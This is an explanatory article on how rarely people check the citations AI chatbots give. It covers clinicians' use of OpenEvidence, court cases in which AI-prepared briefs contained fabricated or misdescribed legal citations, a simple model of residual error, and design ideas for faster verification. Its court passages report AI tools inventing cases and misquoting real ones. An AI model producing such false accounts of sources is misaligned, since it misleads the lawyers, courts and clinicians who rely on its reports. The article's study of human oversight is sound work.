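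In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Even though they were judging accuracy, the students clicked on or hovered over fewer than 25% of the references for every chatbot. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

| Setting | How often people checked | What counted as a check |
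|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google searches | About 1% | Clicking on a cited source |
| Rating trust in answers (Ding and colleagues) | 9.8% | Hovering over a citation |
| Judging accuracy, ChatGPT only (Ouyang and Narechania) | About 12% | Clicking on a reference |
| Answering questions online (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | 25.8% | Clicking on a source |
| Answering questions aloud with a researcher (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | 63.8% | Clicking on a source |

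The settings differ in many ways, but the highest rate by far came from the 16 people who had to think aloud to a researcher. A hospital that watches a few pharmacists try a new assistant could therefore greatly overestimate how often they will check its citations later.

None of these studies tested professionals at work. A pharmacist looking up a dose has far more reason to check the citation than someone looking up a recipe, and knows more about which doses look wrong. But pharmacists have less time, and may ask similar questions dozens of times a day.

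### What clinicians ask

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes an October 2026 *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, a tool that cites its sources. Patel and colleagues examined about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to the tool between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. Relative to their share of the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduating used it most.

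Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the questions were about clinical decisions and 13.9% about diagnosis. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment. The pharmacist's question about tramadol is therefore closer to everyday use than the diagnostic puzzles common in medical benchmarks.

Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of clinicians' questions fell outside their own specialty, depending on the field. Emergency medicine had the highest share, and 70% of surgeons' questions were about nonsurgical topics. These figures are less alarming given that emergency doctors see every kind of illness and surgeons' patients can also have diabetes or kidney disease.

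Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, argues that clinicians often use the tool where they are least able to judge the answer, which increases the risk of automation bias. This makes the citations more important. A surgeon might notice bad advice about an operation without opening a source, but might need the drug label to notice a wrong dose of tramadol.

The study did not measure whether the answers were accurate, whether they changed care or whether patients benefited. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA Network, which published it, licenses content to the company. In an accompanying editorial, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit" and that a citation is not validation. As Jeannot summarises the second point, a reference doesn't guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the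 patient.

Speed is a good reason for clinicians to use these tools. Common Sense Family Doctor, whose professional association has a partnership with OpenEvidence, describes a 2022 study of 31 generalist physicians using online resources. They needed more than five minutes to find an answer to 32% of their questions, which is too slow during an appointment. Opening and reading every source would use up some of the time the AI saves.

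Physicians may also be less likely to check citations when an answer agrees with them. In a 2025 study of five patients with common conditions, described in the same post, OpenEvidence's recommendations mostly reinforced the physicians' plans. A physician whose plan is wrong has little reason to open the source behind an answer that supports that plan.

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's errors add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a pharmacist forgets that a patient has poor kidney function and asks only for the maximum dose of tramadol. The assistant answers "400 mg" without asking about the kidneys, and cites section 2.1 of the label. If the pharmacist opens the citation, it will support the answer, because the pharmacist is still checking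 the maximum dose without considering the patient's kidneys.

Connecting the assistant to the patient's record could prevent that mistake. On 3 December OpenEvidence began offering any US practice a free version that does this, though its announcement gave no data on accuracy or patient outcomes. The assistant could still retrieve an old kidney result, so Seugling advises clinicians to check what it took from the record against the record itself.

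### What court records show about checking

Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, and opposing lawyers usually have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Even so, US courts have dealt with so many AI fabrications that, according to LLRX, it would be unreasonable to list them. Some of the errors in these cases are harder to catch than others.

An invented case is the easiest false citation to catch, because a search for its name finds nothing. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge in Massachusetts who found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

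AI tools that search a legal database cite fewer invented cases, but they can still misquote or misdescribe real ones. This happened in *United States v. Farris*, the April 2026 appeal over a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments. The lawyer had left "staff" to supervise the AI's work. The court held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", because he still had to verify what the brief said about them.

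*Farris* is only one case, so it can't show how often a tool like CoCounsel makes such mistakes.

A false description in the writer's own words is harder to catch than a false quotation, which a reader can detect fairly easily by searching the opinion for the quoted words. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. Finding the errors then required reading the cases, because a text search would no longer expose them.

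That lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. The lawyer had assigned the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without personally verifying the citations. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm.

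In both *Farris* and *Leiske*, the lawyer relied on other people to check, and the errors still reached the court. An organisation that records only whether someone completed a check would miss this problem.

Court records also include only the errors that somebody caught, so they can't show how many get through. In *Leiske*, the other side found the errors. Nobody in medicine has the job of challenging each answer, so the share of errors missed may be higher there.

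### How a more accurate system can leave more errors

A simple model shows how accuracy and checking interact. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the chance that a reviewer checks an answer, and d the chance that a check finds the error. The share of answers with an error that nobody catches is:

residual error = e × (1 − c × d)

The figures in this table are invented. The first system answers from memory, and its reviewers are wary because it gives no sources. The second retrieves and cites documents, so it makes fewer errors and each check works better, but its reviewers trust it and rarely check. The last column shows the second system with wary reviewers.

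| | Memory, wary reviewers | Citations, trusting reviewers | Citations, wary reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (e) | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Chance of a check (c) | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that a check finds the error (d) | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Residual error | 4.4% | 4.9% | 2.2% |

With trusting reviewers, the cited system leaves 49 errors per 1,000 answers, compared with 44 for the less accurate memory system. The cited system would leave fewer errors than the memory system if its reviewers checked more than about 30% of its answers.

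This reversal requires fairly careful reviewers to begin with. If nobody checked the cited system at all, its residual error would be 6%. The memory system could beat that only if its reviewers caught more than 40% of its errors:

1 − 6/10 = 40%

Without sources, participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did much worse than this, answering correctly only 19.5% of the time when Theta was wrong. A cited system with these error rates would leave people like them with fewer errors even if they never opened a citation. The danger is greater for a careful professional, such as a pharmacist who used to look up every dose but stops because the assistant now provides links.

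The model also helps explain why people stop checking. On average, the number of checks needed to find one error is:

1 / (e × d)

A reviewer would need about 19 checks to find one error from the cited system in the table. If the system's error rate fell to 1%, that would rise to about 111. A pharmacist who checked five answers a day would then find an error about once every three weeks and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time, though skipping the checks could be a serious mistake if the rare error is a fatal dose.

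The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and equally likely to be checked. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on the answers most likely to be wrong or to cause harm, although participants in the Theta experiment didn't manage this. The formula also assumes that d is the same for every error, but d would be close to zero for a mistake that the source seems to confirm, as when the pharmacist's question doesn't mention the patient's kidneys. It would also be low for a missing recommendation, because there is no citation to open.

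### Making checks faster and more likely

If better design raised the share of answers that reviewers check from 20% to 70%, as in the table, they would make 500 more checks per 1,000 answers and catch 27 more errors. If each check added about a minute, as clicking did in the Theta experiment, the extra checks would take more than eight hours. If the evidence were already on the screen and each check took ten seconds, they would take less than an hour and a half.

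Showing the exact passage beside each claim is a promising alternative to linking to a long document. Seven of the nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined showed some kind of preview when users hovered over a reference. The students hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that people prefer a quick look to opening the source. A preview that shows only a title or web address helps readers identify the source but doesn't let them check the claim.

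Even the exact passage can mislead, since section 2.1 of the label would match an answer of "400 mg". A safer display would include the patient's latest clearance and its date, like the approval screen for the clinic's agent. It would also show every passage in the label about dosing in kidney disease, including those the answer didn't cite.

The pharmacist could then see the conflict without knowing in advance that an exception existed.

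Where the sources appear may also affect whether people check them. In the Theta experiment, people clicked on sources less often when the answer included an explanation (23.5%) than when it didn't (28.1%), though the difference was marginally significant. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation. They also suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, since many participants overlooked the ones in Theta's answers. They did not test either idea.

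Labels that rate the sources could make readers more or less likely to check them. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature grades evidence from A (strong) to D (minimal), according to Common Sense Family Doctor. A doctor who sees a D may look more closely. But an answer may still misreport evidence graded A or apply it to the wrong patient. In the study by Ding and colleagues, random citations were enough to raise trust, so a high grade might also persuade some readers that they needn't open the source.

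A hospital could require staff to check the citations for the most dangerous answers. For example, a pharmacist might have to select the passage that supports an opioid dose before approving it. This demands more than clicking a box marked "I have checked the source", which people can do without reading anything. But if the rule covered every answer, staff would probably start selecting passages without thinking.

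To measure whether a design works, a hospital can estimate c from the system's logs, which record how often people open sources. To estimate d, it could give pharmacists practice cases with known errors and count how many errors they find after opening the source. If they found 60 of 100, the true rate would probably be between about 50% and 70%. The cases should include wrong answers whose citations seem to support them, because a pharmacist who catches only broken links and obvious mismatches would still miss the kidney limit.
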